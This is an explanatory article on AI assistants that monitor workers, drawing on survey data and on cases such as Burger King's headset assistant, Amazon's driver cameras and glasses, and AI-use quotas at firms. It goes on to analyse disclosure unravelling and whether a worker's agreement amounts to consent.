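# When workers cannot refuse AI assistants that monitor them

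## What are AI assistants that monitor workers, and how common are they?

A monitoring assistant is an AI tool that helps a worker do a task and also records or rates the worker. Delivery companies put these tools in vans, restaurants put them in headsets, and many kinds of firms install them on office computers. Employers usually justify monitoring on grounds of productivity, loss prevention and security. In *Surveillance and Algorithmic Management at Work*, a review for Ontario's privacy commissioner, Molnar (2025) accepts that monitoring can also serve safety and training, but concludes that a disproportionate share of it aims to control workers and raise output.

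### What happens to the data

These tools all work in much the same way. A sensor or program records something, such as video from a dashboard camera, sound from a microphone, the time of each barcode scan, or the keys a typist presses. Software then uses the recording to infer something it does not directly show, such as whether a worker is distracted or friendly. This inference can be wrong. For example, if video shows that a driver's eyes left the road for two seconds, the software may label the driver distracted when they were checking a mirror.

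The result then goes to two places. The worker gets it at once, as an alert, a prompt or an instruction. A manager gets it as a log entry, a score or a saved clip, and can come back to it weeks later when setting pay and shifts or deciding whom to discipline. The two outputs look like this in practice:

- Van camera: the driver hears an alert when the software infers inattention; the company gets a log of speed, location and distracted moments.
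- Headset: Burger King's assistant tells staff that a soda fountain is running low; it also tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you", according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026).
- Call-centre prompt: the agent sees a suggested reply during the call; the supervisor sees a rating of the agent's tone and wording.
- Warehouse scanner: the picker sees which item comes next; the manager sees how long each item took. (A body sensor does the same with lifting: a buzz for the worker, a tally for the safety manager.)
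- Office software: the employee gets a reminder after a stretch without typing; the manager gets a record of applications, keystrokes and idle time.

*How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026) describes call-centre software that suggests what agents should say next and also tracks the tone, emotion and content of the conversation to monitor their performance. An employer could discard the performance rating and keep the suggestions, but both need the same recording of the call.

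These tools also tend to gather more than the task needs. Molnar's inventory of workplace technologies includes keystroke loggers that capture passwords and private messages along with the work, and audio recorders that can identify a speaker by voiceprint. Voiceprints, like face scans and fingerprints, are biometric data, meaning measurements of the body that can identify a person. An employer or software vendor that holds any of this data can put it to a secondary use, meaning a purpose other than the one given when it was collected. According to ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), researchers at Vanderbilt, Northeastern and the University of California, Berkeley, found that some of the most common monitoring programs had passed workers' names and email addresses to hundreds of data brokers and technology companies without clearly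 disclosing it.

A lot of monitoring software does not assist the worker. A keystroke logger that runs silently in the background, for example, falls outside the definition. The surveys described below do not distinguish such software from assistants, so their figures cover much more than assistants.

### Three ways of being unable to refuse

The simplest way to keep workers from refusing monitoring is to require it. Amazon's delivery drivers, for instance, had to hand over biometric data to keep their jobs, even though they work for contractors, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Workplace surveillance is becoming the new normal for U.S. workers*.

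An employer can also allow workers to refuse the assistant but penalise those who do. A cashier who doesn't wear the headset may get fewer shifts the next month, or a remark about attitude in the annual review, even though no one said the headset was compulsory.

In another situation, the employer does not penalize refusal, but the worker still cannot refuse because the work runs through the tool. A warehouse picker who puts down the scanner does not know what to pick, and an agent who logs out of the call software gets no calls. This is probably the most common of the three situations because so much work now passes through a device. In a European Commission survey of 2024–25, more than 90% of workers in the European Union used digital devices on the job. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the Associated Press that anyone using a machine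 issued by an employer should expect some type of monitoring.

A tool is de facto mandatory when it is optional on paper but a worker who refused it would lose their job, pay, standing or ability to do the work. This is true for both the cashier and the picker. A ban on retaliation would protect the cashier's shifts but would not help the picker, who needs another way to find the next item, or a scanner that does not report the time.

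The consequences of refusing a monitoring tool depend heavily on the terms of employment. As Hertel-Fernandez (2024) explains in *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, most nonunion private-sector workers in the United States are employed "at will", so their employer can discipline or dismiss them for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason. Some reasons, such as race, remain illegal. Because refusing a tool can lead to dismissal under those terms, managers seldom need to call it compulsory.

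Collective bargaining is negotiation between an employer and a union that produces a binding contract for a group of workers. Most American union contracts require the employer to show just cause before dismissing someone and to discipline in steps, so a worker who objects to a tool has a procedure to rely on. In Germany and some other countries, employees also elect a works council, which the employer must by law consult, or reach agreement with, before making certain decisions.

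### How many workers do employers monitor?

Estimates run from 17% of workers to 90% of firms, and much of that spread comes from the wording of the question.

The most detailed American figures come from Hertel-Fernandez, for whom the polling firm YouGov interviewed 1,273 US workers online in July 2024. He asked how regularly, to the best of their knowledge, their organisation used each of four kinds of electronic monitoring, and 68.5% reported at least one kind some or all of the time. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger telephone survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which reached 70,316 people across all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Interviewers asked whether the employer used digital tools to monitor each of a list of things,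 from hours worked to social media profiles.

| What the employer monitors | US workers, 2024 (Hertel-Fernandez) | EU workers, 2024–25 (Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Work or workplace, by camera | 45% | 14% |
| Use of computers and phones | 52% of those who regularly use them at work | internet 14%, calls and emails 12%, computer use 11% |
| Location | 27%, including badges and key cards | vehicles 9%, workplace sensors 4% |
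| Entry, exit and movement, e.g. by swipe card | counted under location | 36% |
| Hours worked | no separate question | 37% |
| Speed or quality of work | 37% | no separate question |

The gap between the American and European figures on cameras comes partly from how the questions were worded. Hertel-Fernandez asked about video cameras that monitor "your work or workplace", and a shop worker could reasonably count the security camera over the door. The European question was narrower, about monitoring workers' activities. But wording cannot explain the whole gap, because answers to the same question differed just as much within Europe. Half of Romanian workers reported cameras, compared with 5% of German workers. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues suggest that legal restrictions may help explain the low German figures. The American figure for location monitoring looks higher only because it includes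 key cards, which 36% of Europeans reported as a separate item.

Other surveys ask directly about performance, which is closer to what a monitoring assistant does. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2025) surveyed 18,429 US adults by web or post between 13 January and 25 February 2025. When asked how much their employers used technology to monitor their work performance, 12% of employees said a lot, 14% some, 16% a little and 40% not at all, while 17% were not sure, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. *A new world of work*, by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reports a lower figure, with 17% of workers saying that a computer program monitored their performance to a large or some extent. Comparing this with the 26% in Gallup's survey who said "a lot" or "some" makes the gap between the US and Europe smaller and more believable. Pew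 Research Center found that 43% of American employees said their employer tracked how fast they completed tasks, and 54% that it tracked when they started and finished, according to Workplace Insight's *Workplace monitoring is a fact of working life in the US*.

*Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, a California Labor Lab brief by Mac, Yelin and colleagues, uses a survey of 4,014 working-age Californians conducted from November 2022 to May 2023. Among those who had worked in the past week or month, 38% agreed that the person or business they worked for "keeps track of how quickly I am working to complete my job tasks", but only 15% agreed strongly. The statement does not mention electronics, so the 38% could include workers timed by a supervisor by hand and should not be used as an estimate of AI monitoring.

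The California data are more useful for showing who is monitored. In-person workers reported speed monitoring more often than remote workers (43% against 32%), contrary to the usual picture of software spying on people at home. Speed monitoring was, on the whole, most common among the workers with the least room to object. The rate was 27% among people in a single permanent full-time job with regular day shifts, 57% among those who could not count on keeping their job, and 59% among those who found work through an app. In the same survey, 24% of workers said they feared being fired for working too slowly or taking a break, rising to 42% among those without secure jobs.

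Hertel-Fernandez also found that 88% of workers in organisations with 1,000 or more workers reported some monitoring, against 43% in those with fewer than ten. Black workers (82%) and Hispanic workers (73%) reported it more often than white workers (65%), a difference he attributes to the occupations and industries they tend to work in. Union members reported it more often than non-members (85% against 64%), but he leaves open whether employers monitor them more or whether union contracts make them more aware of it. Mac and colleagues found no difference between union members and non-members in speed monitoring.

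These survey figures can be no more accurate than workers' knowledge of how they are monitored. Hertel-Fernandez warns that his figures measure perceptions, since employers in most American settings need not disclose monitoring and some workers will believe they are monitored when they are not. In Gallup's survey, 17% were unsure. Only about half of workers in the European survey said that their employer had explicitly informed them about its monitoring, and workers cannot refuse a tool if they do not know that it records them.

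For *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them. It asked about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm used at least one, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. For monitoring tools alone, the figures were 90%, 67% and 32%. The list includes monitoring the tone of conversations and workers' fatigue or alertness, which headsets and van cameras also infer. But it also includes ordinary software that tracks working time, and a firm counts even if only a few of its staff use a tool. The OECD attributes the high totals to its broad definition and notes that many of the tools involve no AI.

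The closest thing to a count of these assistants is a classification based on European survey data. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) estimates that 7% of EU workers have their location tracked by their employer and their shifts, instructions or pace set by an automated system. This combination is typical of transport, mining and manufacturing. Another 9%, mostly in offices, have their computer activity monitored and their performance scored automatically, and 2% face all of these at once. The survey cannot show whether a single product handles both the monitoring and the automated management, and some of the software, such as a roster program, hardly counts as an assistant. Still, between a tenth and a fifth of workers is a more sensible guess for Europe than the much larger figures for monitoring of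 any kind. The American surveys have no equivalent figure.

It is hard to establish whether the practice is growing. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, states in *Digital Surveillance* that employer surveillance has become more widespread with remote work and a wider choice of tools. The consultancy Gartner found that the share of large firms using monitoring tools had doubled since the start of the pandemic, to about 60%, though Hertel-Fernandez cautions that much private research of this kind does not disclose its methods. Michele Molè, an employment-law researcher at the University of Groningen, told Scientific American that adding a monitoring app to a workplace can be as easy as downloading Spotify.

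*Bossware Comes to California*, which the Berkeley Labor Center published with a coalition of research and labour organisations in October 2026, collects the experiences of 25 California workers in healthcare, warehousing, software engineering, cleaning, sanitation and hospitality. It names dozens of products that are informally called "bossware", meaning software that monitors workers. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) concludes from it that bossware is widespread across industries, especially the kinds that collect biometric data. Twenty-five accounts cannot establish that, but they can show how workers experience monitoring, which no telephone survey does. Víctor Sánchez, director of the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy, a coalition member, told Lansing that the covert tracking of workers' emotions was among the most frightening things they had learned.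 He also described workers who lost their jobs and could not contest it because nobody had made clear whom they could speak to. The coalition is campaigning for stricter law, so its choice of cases is not neutral, but the surveys did not cover either of those experiences.

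## How does an optional assistant become one that workers cannot refuse?

Employers can require monitoring outright, for instance by giving no work to anyone who will not sign a consent form. They can also make an assistant mandatory in practice by building it into equipment the job requires, charging people who decline it, counting its use in performance reviews, or holding a refusal against the worker.

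### Building the assistant into required equipment

Burger King's assistant, Patty, speaks to drive-through staff through the headsets they wear to take orders. It runs on an OpenAI model that Burger King has adapted and is part of a larger software platform called BK Assistant. Burger King's owner, Restaurant Brands International, presented Patty to investors in February 2026, when 500 US restaurants were testing it.

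Much of what Patty does is useful. Employees can ask it how to make a menu item, or tell it to take a dish off the digital menus when an ingredient runs out (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). It also alerts the manager when the drink machine runs low or a customer reports a dirty bathroom. In a company video described in Gizmodo's *Surveillance With a Smile*, Patty talks a worker through assembling an Ultimate Steakhouse Whopper and tells staff when they are one order short of an upselling goal. Patrick Doyle, the parent company's executive chairman, said that replacing an empty flavour cartridge used to take more than a day and now takes an hour (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Burger King to bring AI-based voice coach to Canada later this year*).

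The same system listens for "welcome to Burger King", "please" and "thank you". Thibault Roux, the chain's chief digital officer, said the company asked franchisees and customers how to measure friendliness and then trained the software to recognise such phrases. The company is also working on recognising tone, according to Grocery Gazette's *Burger King cooks up controversial AI chatbot to monitor ‘friendliness’ in stores*. For now, the system infers friendliness by counting words, so a cashier who jokes with every driver could score below one who mumbles the approved phrases.

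Accounts differ on what managers see. Gizmodo reports that a manager can ask Patty for a friendliness score for a particular restaurant or shift, and eWeek's *Burger King's New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness* (2026) likewise describes combined figures on how often staff use the phrases. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* describes a politeness score for each interaction, which managers can compare with speed and accuracy. Burger King told Durbin, "It's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts," and called the key words one of many signals that help managers understand service and recognise their teams. Grocery Gazette quotes a spokesperson who also denied that the company designed the system to track specific words. That is hard to reconcile with Roux's account, or with Doyle's description to investors: "Are they being friendly? Are they saying welcome?"

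Most likely, the software detects the phrases and the company reports them by shift or restaurant. This protects individual workers less than it seems to, because on a quiet shift one person may take every drive-through order, and the score would then reflect that person's work alone.

Patty is hard to refuse because it runs in the headset, and a worker who takes the headset off cannot hear the customer. Burger King says that Patty starts listening when a car pulls in and stops when the interaction ends, as Deseret News (2026) reports, so it should not pick up staff chatting between orders. But workers need the headset while Patty is listening. In its statements to Durbin, Gizmodo and Entrepreneur, the company mentioned no way for a worker to keep the headset on and turn off the phrase count.

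The company could probably offer Patty, its AI assistant, without the monitoring. To answer a question about a recipe, the software needs to hear only that question. Some of its help does depend on hearing customers' orders. For example, Patty can detect a cashier telling a driver that an item has run out and check the stock, according to Business Insider's *Restaurant employees, meet your new AI coworker* (2026). Even that does not require counting how often workers say "please". Roux told Business Insider that Patty is meant to assist workers, not monitor them, though he also joked that the company should call it "assistant manager".

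Franchising also makes it harder for workers to object. Franchisees run more than 95% of Restaurant Brands International's restaurants, so a cashier's employer is usually a local owner, while the chain decides what counts as friendly. The manager who hears the complaint may have no power over the setting. The platform's gradual growth makes objecting harder too. PYMNTS's *Burger King AI Assistant Frees Managers From Back-Office Tasks* reported that in February 2025, a year before Patty's debut, the parent company described BK Assistant as a way for staff to look up operating guidelines, manage inventory and track compliance. Staff who accepted it as a reference tool had no reason to expect that the same platform would later listen to them.

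The extent of the rollout is less clear than the headlines suggested, because Burger King's statements differ on the headset voice, which is the part that listens. Tom Curtis, who runs Burger King in the US and Canada, said in February that the platform would reach all 7,000 restaurants by the end of the year. A spokesperson told Entrepreneur that the web and app platform would reach every US restaurant in 2026, while the headset voice was in a 500-restaurant pilot. Another spokesperson, Kristen Viersen, told The Canadian Press that Burger King intended to launch the voice, called Patty, across the US by the end of the year, and at many of its 380 Canadian restaurants at about the same time. In late November, QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) still described the technology at Burger King and other chains as "being used and tested".

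According to the same trade report, which summarises an investigation by the news outlet Capital & Main, some fast-food systems already produce individual scores and rankings that can influence scheduling, discipline and job security, so the distinction between teams and individuals matters. Burger King says Patty does not score individuals, but a company that already collects the conversations could start doing so with a software update.

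An employer can also make a tool hard to avoid by letting the alternative get worse. Starbucks gave its baristas an AI assistant called Green Dot Assist, which answers questions about recipes and store policy on an iPad. The older system combined an intranet with recipe cards, according to Moneywise's *Burger King, Starbucks enlist AI ‘assistants’ to memorize recipes and check inventory*. One barista told Business Insider that nobody in their store used the assistant because they did not trust its answers, but that Starbucks had reorganised its internal information to suit it, which made it harder to look things up by hand. This is one person's account, and neither publication describes Green Dot as rating baristas. If the account is right, baristas could still ignore the assistant, but they spent longer looking things up.

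### Putting a price on refusal

West Virginia's insurance agency for public employees planned to charge members more if they did not use Go365, an app from the insurer Humana. Members earned points by logging steps, exercise and health checks. According to press reports at the time, those who did not earn enough points would pay an extra $25 a month in premiums and have a $500 higher deductible (the amount a patient pays before insurance starts to cover the bills).

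Go365 did not help anyone teach, so it was not strictly a monitoring assistant. It is still a clear example of a financial penalty for refusing, because no teacher stood to lose a job, a class or a good review. A teacher who declined the app and needed enough medical care to use up the deductible would be $800 worse off over a year. That loss would have roughly cancelled the 2% pay rise, worth about $800 to a teacher, that the state's governor, Jim Justice, signed in February 2018.

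Teachers across all 55 of the state's counties walked out on 22 February, the day after he signed it. Their main grievances were low pay and the rising cost of health insurance. Go365 was a smaller one, which many found insulting. Katie Endicott, a teacher in Mingo County, told The New York Times that people thought it very invasive to have to download the app and turn over sensitive information. West Virginia's teachers had no legal right to strike, and the attorney general called the walkout unlawful. They stayed out anyway, even for several days after their union leaders announced a settlement. On 6 March the governor signed a 5% rise for public employees, and the schools reopened the next day. By then the state had also dropped the Go365 penalties and made the app voluntary.

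The strike was probably not the only reason the penalties ended, since public anger about the insurance plan had been building for weeks before it. It probably also helped that the penalty was a set amount of money. Teachers could add up $25 a month, compare it with their pay rise and demand that the state remove it. A cashier who gets fewer shifts after declining a headset has no such figure to point to, and may never know the two are connected.

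Employers more often present a penalty for declining as a reward for accepting. A $25 surcharge for declining an app leaves every worker with the same bill as a $25 discount for accepting it on a premium set $25 higher. The important factor is the size of the gap relative to the worker's pay. A flat charge takes a larger share of a school cook's pay than of a head teacher's, so privacy is effectively most expensive for the workers least able to afford it.

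Supporters of such schemes argue that exercise and screening improve health and lower everybody's premiums, so it is fair to ask non-participants to contribute more. The best evidence against this comes from a trial at the University of Illinois, reported in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2019). Jones, Molitor and Reif randomly assigned nearly 5,000 employees to be eligible or ineligible for a wellness programme, and varied the payment for taking part. After more than two years the programme had raised rates of health screening, but the researchers found no significant effect on medical spending, productivity or self-reported health. The employees who chose to take part had lower medical costs in the year before it began, so a charge on non-participants in such a scheme falls mainly on people who were already less healthy.

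Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, offers a closer parallel to monitoring assistants. Its desktop program logs hours and regularly takes screenshots of the freelancer's screen. Freelancers can bill hours without it, but Upwork guarantees payment for hourly work only when the program has recorded the hours, so a freelancer who turns it off risks not being paid by the client. Losing that guarantee matters most to newcomers who do not yet know which clients to trust.

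### Counting use in reviews and promotions

Since 2025, office workers have faced a different kind of pressure, as their employers buy AI assistants that write, summarise and program, and then check who uses them. These products log use for ordinary reasons such as billing and security. When a manager consults the logs to judge an employee, this secondary use turns a writing aid into a monitoring assistant without any change to the software.

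The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Accenture, a consulting firm with more than 700,000 employees, had begun collecting weekly data on how often individual senior staff logged in to its AI tools, and had told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership roles would require regular use of the tools. A few months earlier, its chief executive, Julie Sweet, had told investors that Accenture was letting go of people it did not think it could retrain in the skills it needed. Some employees complained to the newspaper that the tools were poor. Managers who wanted promotion now had a reason to open the tools every week even if they thought them useless, although no one had ordered them to log in on a given day.

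Accenture exempted staff in 12 European countries and those working on US federal contracts from the policy. The firm could therefore run its business without counting those employees' logins, which makes it harder to argue that the count is essential to the job.

Other employers have stated the expectation more bluntly. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo that made AI use a baseline expectation and added questions about it to performance and peer reviews. He wrote that staff who wanted to opt out were "welcome to try", but that he could not see it working. Two months later, Julia Liuson, a senior Microsoft executive, told managers that using AI was no longer optional and that they should consider employees' use of it when assessing performance. Meta, which in 2026 also began recording what employees do on their computers, announced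 that it would assess staff on the impact they achieve with AI.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, fired engineers for not signing up for AI coding tools, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said on a podcast in August 2025. The company had bought licences for two tools, and colleagues told him it would take months to get half the engineers using them. He posted a message telling every engineer to sign up by the end of the week, and called those who had not to a meeting on the Saturday. Some had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip, and he fired the rest. Armstrong conceded that the approach was heavy-handed.

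Employers have a serious argument for checking whether workers use AI assistants. Learning a new tool slows people down before it speeds them up, so a manager who looks only at output may see only the early drop. Firms have long required staff to adopt new equipment, and an accountant who refused to use spreadsheets would soon have lost the job. An employer that believes AI will change its whole business may reasonably want to know early who is not learning to use it.

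But this is an argument for training people and then judging their work. Once employees have had time to learn a useful tool, their work should get better or faster. Counting logins after that mostly rewards compliance, and it is easy to game because a consultant can open the program on Monday morning, ask it something trivial and get on with the job. A manager also can't tell from the count whether an employee is stubborn or tried the tool carefully and found that it made mistakes. Meta's stated standard, the impact of AI on someone's work, is better in this respect because it leaves room for judgment, though an employee who achieves the same result without AI may still get no credit.

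### Reading refusal as a bad sign

Workers may feel they have to accept monitoring even if their employer doesn't penalize refusal. If the best workers volunteer their records, anyone who withholds theirs starts to look suspicious, an effect economists call unravelling.

In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why sellers who know more than their customers would disclose what they know. If sellers can prove the quality of their products at no cost, buyers will assume that a seller who offers no proof has something to hide. The seller of the best product therefore proves its quality, then the seller of the second-best does so to avoid being grouped with worse ones, and so on down to the worst. *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), by the law professor Scott Peppet, applies this argument to personal information, noting that cheap sensors and digital records let people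 prove things about themselves that they once could not, such as how carefully they drive. Giving people control over their own data does not stop the pressure to disclose, because each person who chooses to disclose makes it harder for the next one to stay silent.

Suppose a delivery company lets its drivers choose whether to share the record from their van cameras. The drivers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The record shows a driver's quality exactly, and the company values each driver who shares it at that number. For a driver, the stress and loss of privacy from sharing are as bad as being valued 10 points lower. The company cannot see the quality of drivers who refuse, so it values each of them at the average for that group.

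At first nobody shares, and the company values every driver at 50. A driver of quality 75 would get 75 by sharing, minus a cost of 10. The remaining 65 is more than 50, so this driver shares, as does anyone above 60. The drivers who still refuse range from 0 to 60 and average 30. A driver of quality 45, who was better off refusing at first, now gains by sharing, because 35 is more than 30.

| Average quality of those refusing | Drivers who gain by sharing | Drivers who still refuse |
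|---|---|---|
| 50 | above 60 | 0 to 60 |
| 30 | above 40 | 0 to 40 |
| 20 | above 30 | 0 to 30 |
| 15 | above 25 | 0 to 25 |
| 12.5 | above 22.5 | 0 to 22.5 |
| 10 (the resting point) | above 20 | 0 to 20 |

The process stops at the driver who does equally well by sharing or refusing. If that driver's quality is *t* and sharing costs *c*, sharing gives the driver *t* − *c*. Refusing gives the average quality of all drivers from 0 to *t*, which is *t*/2. The two are equal when *t* = 2*c*, so with a cost of 10 the threshold is 20. If sharing cost nothing, the threshold would be zero and everyone but the worst driver would share, which is Grossman and Milgrom's result. If it cost 50 or more, nobody would share.

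Four in five drivers end up sharing, and most drivers are worse off than when nobody could share and each got 50. A driver of quality 45 now gets 35 after the 10-point burden of sharing, and would get only 10 by refusing. Only drivers of quality above 60 gain. The average driver loses 8 points, because the company's valuations still average 50 while 80% of drivers bear the burden of sharing. Yet every sharer chose to share, and the company had no policy of penalising anyone.

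The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real workplace. The example also assumes that drivers know how the company thinks, that the company reasons correctly about drivers who refuse, and that the camera measures quality perfectly, none of which fully holds in real workplaces.

If the company knows that the camera's records contain errors, it will give them less weight, and good drivers will gain less by sharing. If it bases half its valuation on the record and half on the general average of 50, a driver of quality 80 who shares gets 65, less the cost of 10. The first drivers to share are then those above 70 instead of those above 60. If the record counts for only a fifth, even a perfect driver gets 60, which after the cost is no better than refusing, so unravelling never starts. Errors do not always protect privacy, however. Once many drivers share, a weak driver may share too,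 hoping that an inaccurate record will be flattering.

Innocent reasons for refusing make a larger difference. Some drivers will refuse because they dislike cameras on principle, have a medical condition they would rather not reveal, or have seen a friend suffer from a false alert. Suppose that one driver in five refuses for reasons like these, regardless of how well they drive. The refusers now include some excellent drivers, so their average is about 32 instead of 10. The threshold for everyone else rises from 20 to about 42, and fewer than half of all drivers share. Workers therefore have a reason to refuse together and to say why, since every good worker who refuses openly makes refusal look less bad for the others. Armstrong assumed the opposite at his Saturday meeting at Coinbase, where anyone who had not signed up had to supply an excuse.

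People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In a laboratory experiment that Jin, Luca and Martin reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number, and the first earned more the higher the guess. In theory, the second player should guess 1 after silence, but the guesses were too high, and players with low numbers often profited by keeping quiet. A manager with software to compare many workers might be more suspicious than a student in a laboratory, though nobody has run that experiment on monitoring assistants.

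A rule could also forbid employers to penalise workers for refusing. In the example, employers would have to value every refuser at 50, however many good drivers chose to share. Unravelling would stop after its first step, with only drivers above 60 sharing. The best workers would still volunteer, and preventing that would also require a ban on rewarding those who share. Employers would resist such a ban, because many of them bought the cameras to reward good drivers.

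Such a rule is also hard to enforce, since a manager can draw the conclusion without writing it down. Laws on pay history show another weakness. Several American states and cities forbid employers to ask job applicants what they earned before, but applicants may still volunteer it. When Agan, Cowgill and Gee surveyed American workers in 2020, about a quarter said they would disclose their salary whether or not the employer asked. Applicants with high salaries gain the most from disclosing, and an employer who hears from several of them can guess that those who stay silent earned less.

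## Is a worker's agreement to be monitored really consent?

In March 2021 Amazon told its roughly 75,000 delivery drivers in the United States to sign a "biometric consent" form, and those who refused lost their jobs. Vice's *Amazon Delivery Drivers Forced to Sign ‘Biometric Consent’ Form or Lose Job* (2021) quoted parts of the form. Drivers who signed let Amazon photograph them in the van, turn the photograph into biometric data to confirm who was driving, and store and use that data. They also let Amazon track the van's location, speed, acceleration, braking, turns and distance from the vehicle in front. The cameras, made by Netradyne, can detect a yawn, a distracted look or an unfastened seatbelt.

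About 800 contractors, not Amazon, employed these drivers, although Amazon controlled much of their work, including training, uniforms and delivery quotas. The owner of one contractor told Vice about a driver who refused to sign, and described the conversation as heartbreaking. The owner had not written the form, and spoke anonymously for fear that Amazon would retaliate.

Amazon defended the cameras as a safety measure, citing a fall in accidents during its trial. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the threat of dismissal made the consent meaningless, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon sends thousands of US drivers biometric monitoring consent forms*. But nearly every workplace rule carries the same threat, including rules that hardly anyone minds, so the threat alone cannot show whether the consent was real.

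### The glasses that drivers may decline

Amazon has promised drivers a choice about its next device, a pair of smart glasses it showed in October 2025. In *What it’s like to wear Amazon’s new smart glasses for delivery drivers*, Bishop described a simulated delivery in which green text in the right lens told him which package to find. The glasses scanned the label when he looked at it, showed him where to walk, and photographed the package on the doorstep. Amazon told him that the glasses would be fully optional for both contractors and drivers, even after the full rollout, and that drivers could turn off all the sensors with a button.

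Amazon's rollout of smart glasses to delivery drivers has been modest. Road to VR's *Amazon is Developing Smart Glasses to Allow Delivery Drivers to Work Hands-free* relayed a report that Amazon planned a first run of 100,000 units, which would reach drivers as early as the second quarter of 2026. *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg Opinion column by Dave Lee, reports that by late September 2026 the target was 5,000 drivers by the end of the year and more than 20,000 by the end of 2027. The glasses take a picture every few seconds while the driver is on foot. The pictures feed Amazon's mapping system, and people review them after software blurs faces and number plates. Amazon says that it uses the data only to improve delivery and that surveillance was never the intent.

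Others doubt that wearing the glasses will stay optional. Fight for the Future, a campaign group, asserts in *Tell Amazon* that Amazon will soon require them. This contradicts Amazon's statements, and neither Bishop's nor Lee's reporting supports it. Jacobin's *Amazon Is Perfecting Total Surveillance of Its Workforce* (2026), an opinion piece by a former driver, makes the better point that the van cameras monitor drivers on the road and the glasses switch on when the van parks, so a driver with both would be on camera for nearly the whole shift.

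Amazon's statement is probably true for now. Most drivers do not have the glasses, and even the 2027 target covers only about a quarter as many drivers as received the 2021 form, so a driver who declines them will not stand out. Longer routes are the likelier threat to that choice. Amazon told Bishop that early tests had saved up to 30 minutes a shift. If it later planned routes around the pace of drivers who wear the glasses, a driver without them would finish late every day, and the glasses would become mandatory in practice even if the policy stayed the same. There is no evidence that Amazon has done this.

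### What the 2021 form lacked

A worker's agreement counts as consent if the worker knows what they are agreeing to and can refuse or later withdraw without penalty. Most accounts add that consent must be specific, so agreeing to one use of data does not mean agreeing to every use.

Amazon's form did best at informing drivers. It listed the photograph, the biometric data and many driving measurements. But it referred vaguely to "certain Technology", and the clauses Vice quoted did not mention that the cameras can detect yawns and distracted looks.

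The form did worse on everything else. One signature covered both the face data and the record of the van's movements, so a driver who accepted a speed log but objected to facial recognition could not agree to only one. Drivers could not refuse consent, or later withdraw it, and keep the job, because the form made consent "a condition" of delivering packages for Amazon.

The form is better understood as a signed notice than as consent. Drivers learned the terms from it, and their signatures gave Amazon proof that they had seen them. That proof can matter in court. Illinois's biometric privacy law, for example, accepts a release that an employee signs as a condition of employment.

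### Does staying in the job amount to consent?

Defenders of the form can argue that the signature hardly matters, because the driver consents by taking the job and keeping it. Adults may accept burdens in exchange for pay. A driver who knows about the camera and stays has decided that the job is better than the alternatives, and banning such jobs would remove the option the driver prefers.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that a choice between bad options is still voluntary if the people who limited the options acted within their rights. On his view, a worker who must choose between an unpleasant job and going hungry chooses voluntarily, provided nobody wronged the worker. G. A. Cohen, a socialist critic of Nozick, replied that this makes freedom depend on rights in an absurd way, since it implies that a justly imprisoned murderer is not unfree.

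Nozick's own earlier paper, "Coercion" (1969), supplies a stronger objection to the form. It distinguishes threats from offers by comparing them with a baseline, which is what would otherwise have happened in the normal or morally expected course of events. Someone who refuses an offer ends up no worse off than the baseline, while someone who defies a threat ends up worse off. The normal and moral baselines differ in Nozick's example of an owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

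A van driver who had worked without a face scan until March 2021 could expect to go on doing so. "Sign or lose your job" was a threat to that driver, because refusing left them worse off. For someone who applied that June, the same form was an offer, because they had no job to lose and turning down a van with a camera left them where they were.

A defender can reply that most American employers may dismiss workers at will, so the existing driver had no claim to the job either. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) supports this reply because it ties the baseline to what a person has a right to. On that view, the form did not coerce a driver whom the contractor could dismiss at any time, but it would have coerced one whose union contract required just cause for dismissal. The disagreement is therefore about whether people who do a job well are entitled to keep it. American law mostly gives them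 no such right, though they may still have a moral claim to the job.

Under the distinction between threats and offers, Amazon would also be threatening nobody after some years, once new drivers had replaced those who had worked without a camera. Yet every driver would still work under the same conditions. If those conditions were objectionable in 2021, they would presumably still be objectionable then, so coercion cannot be the whole complaint.

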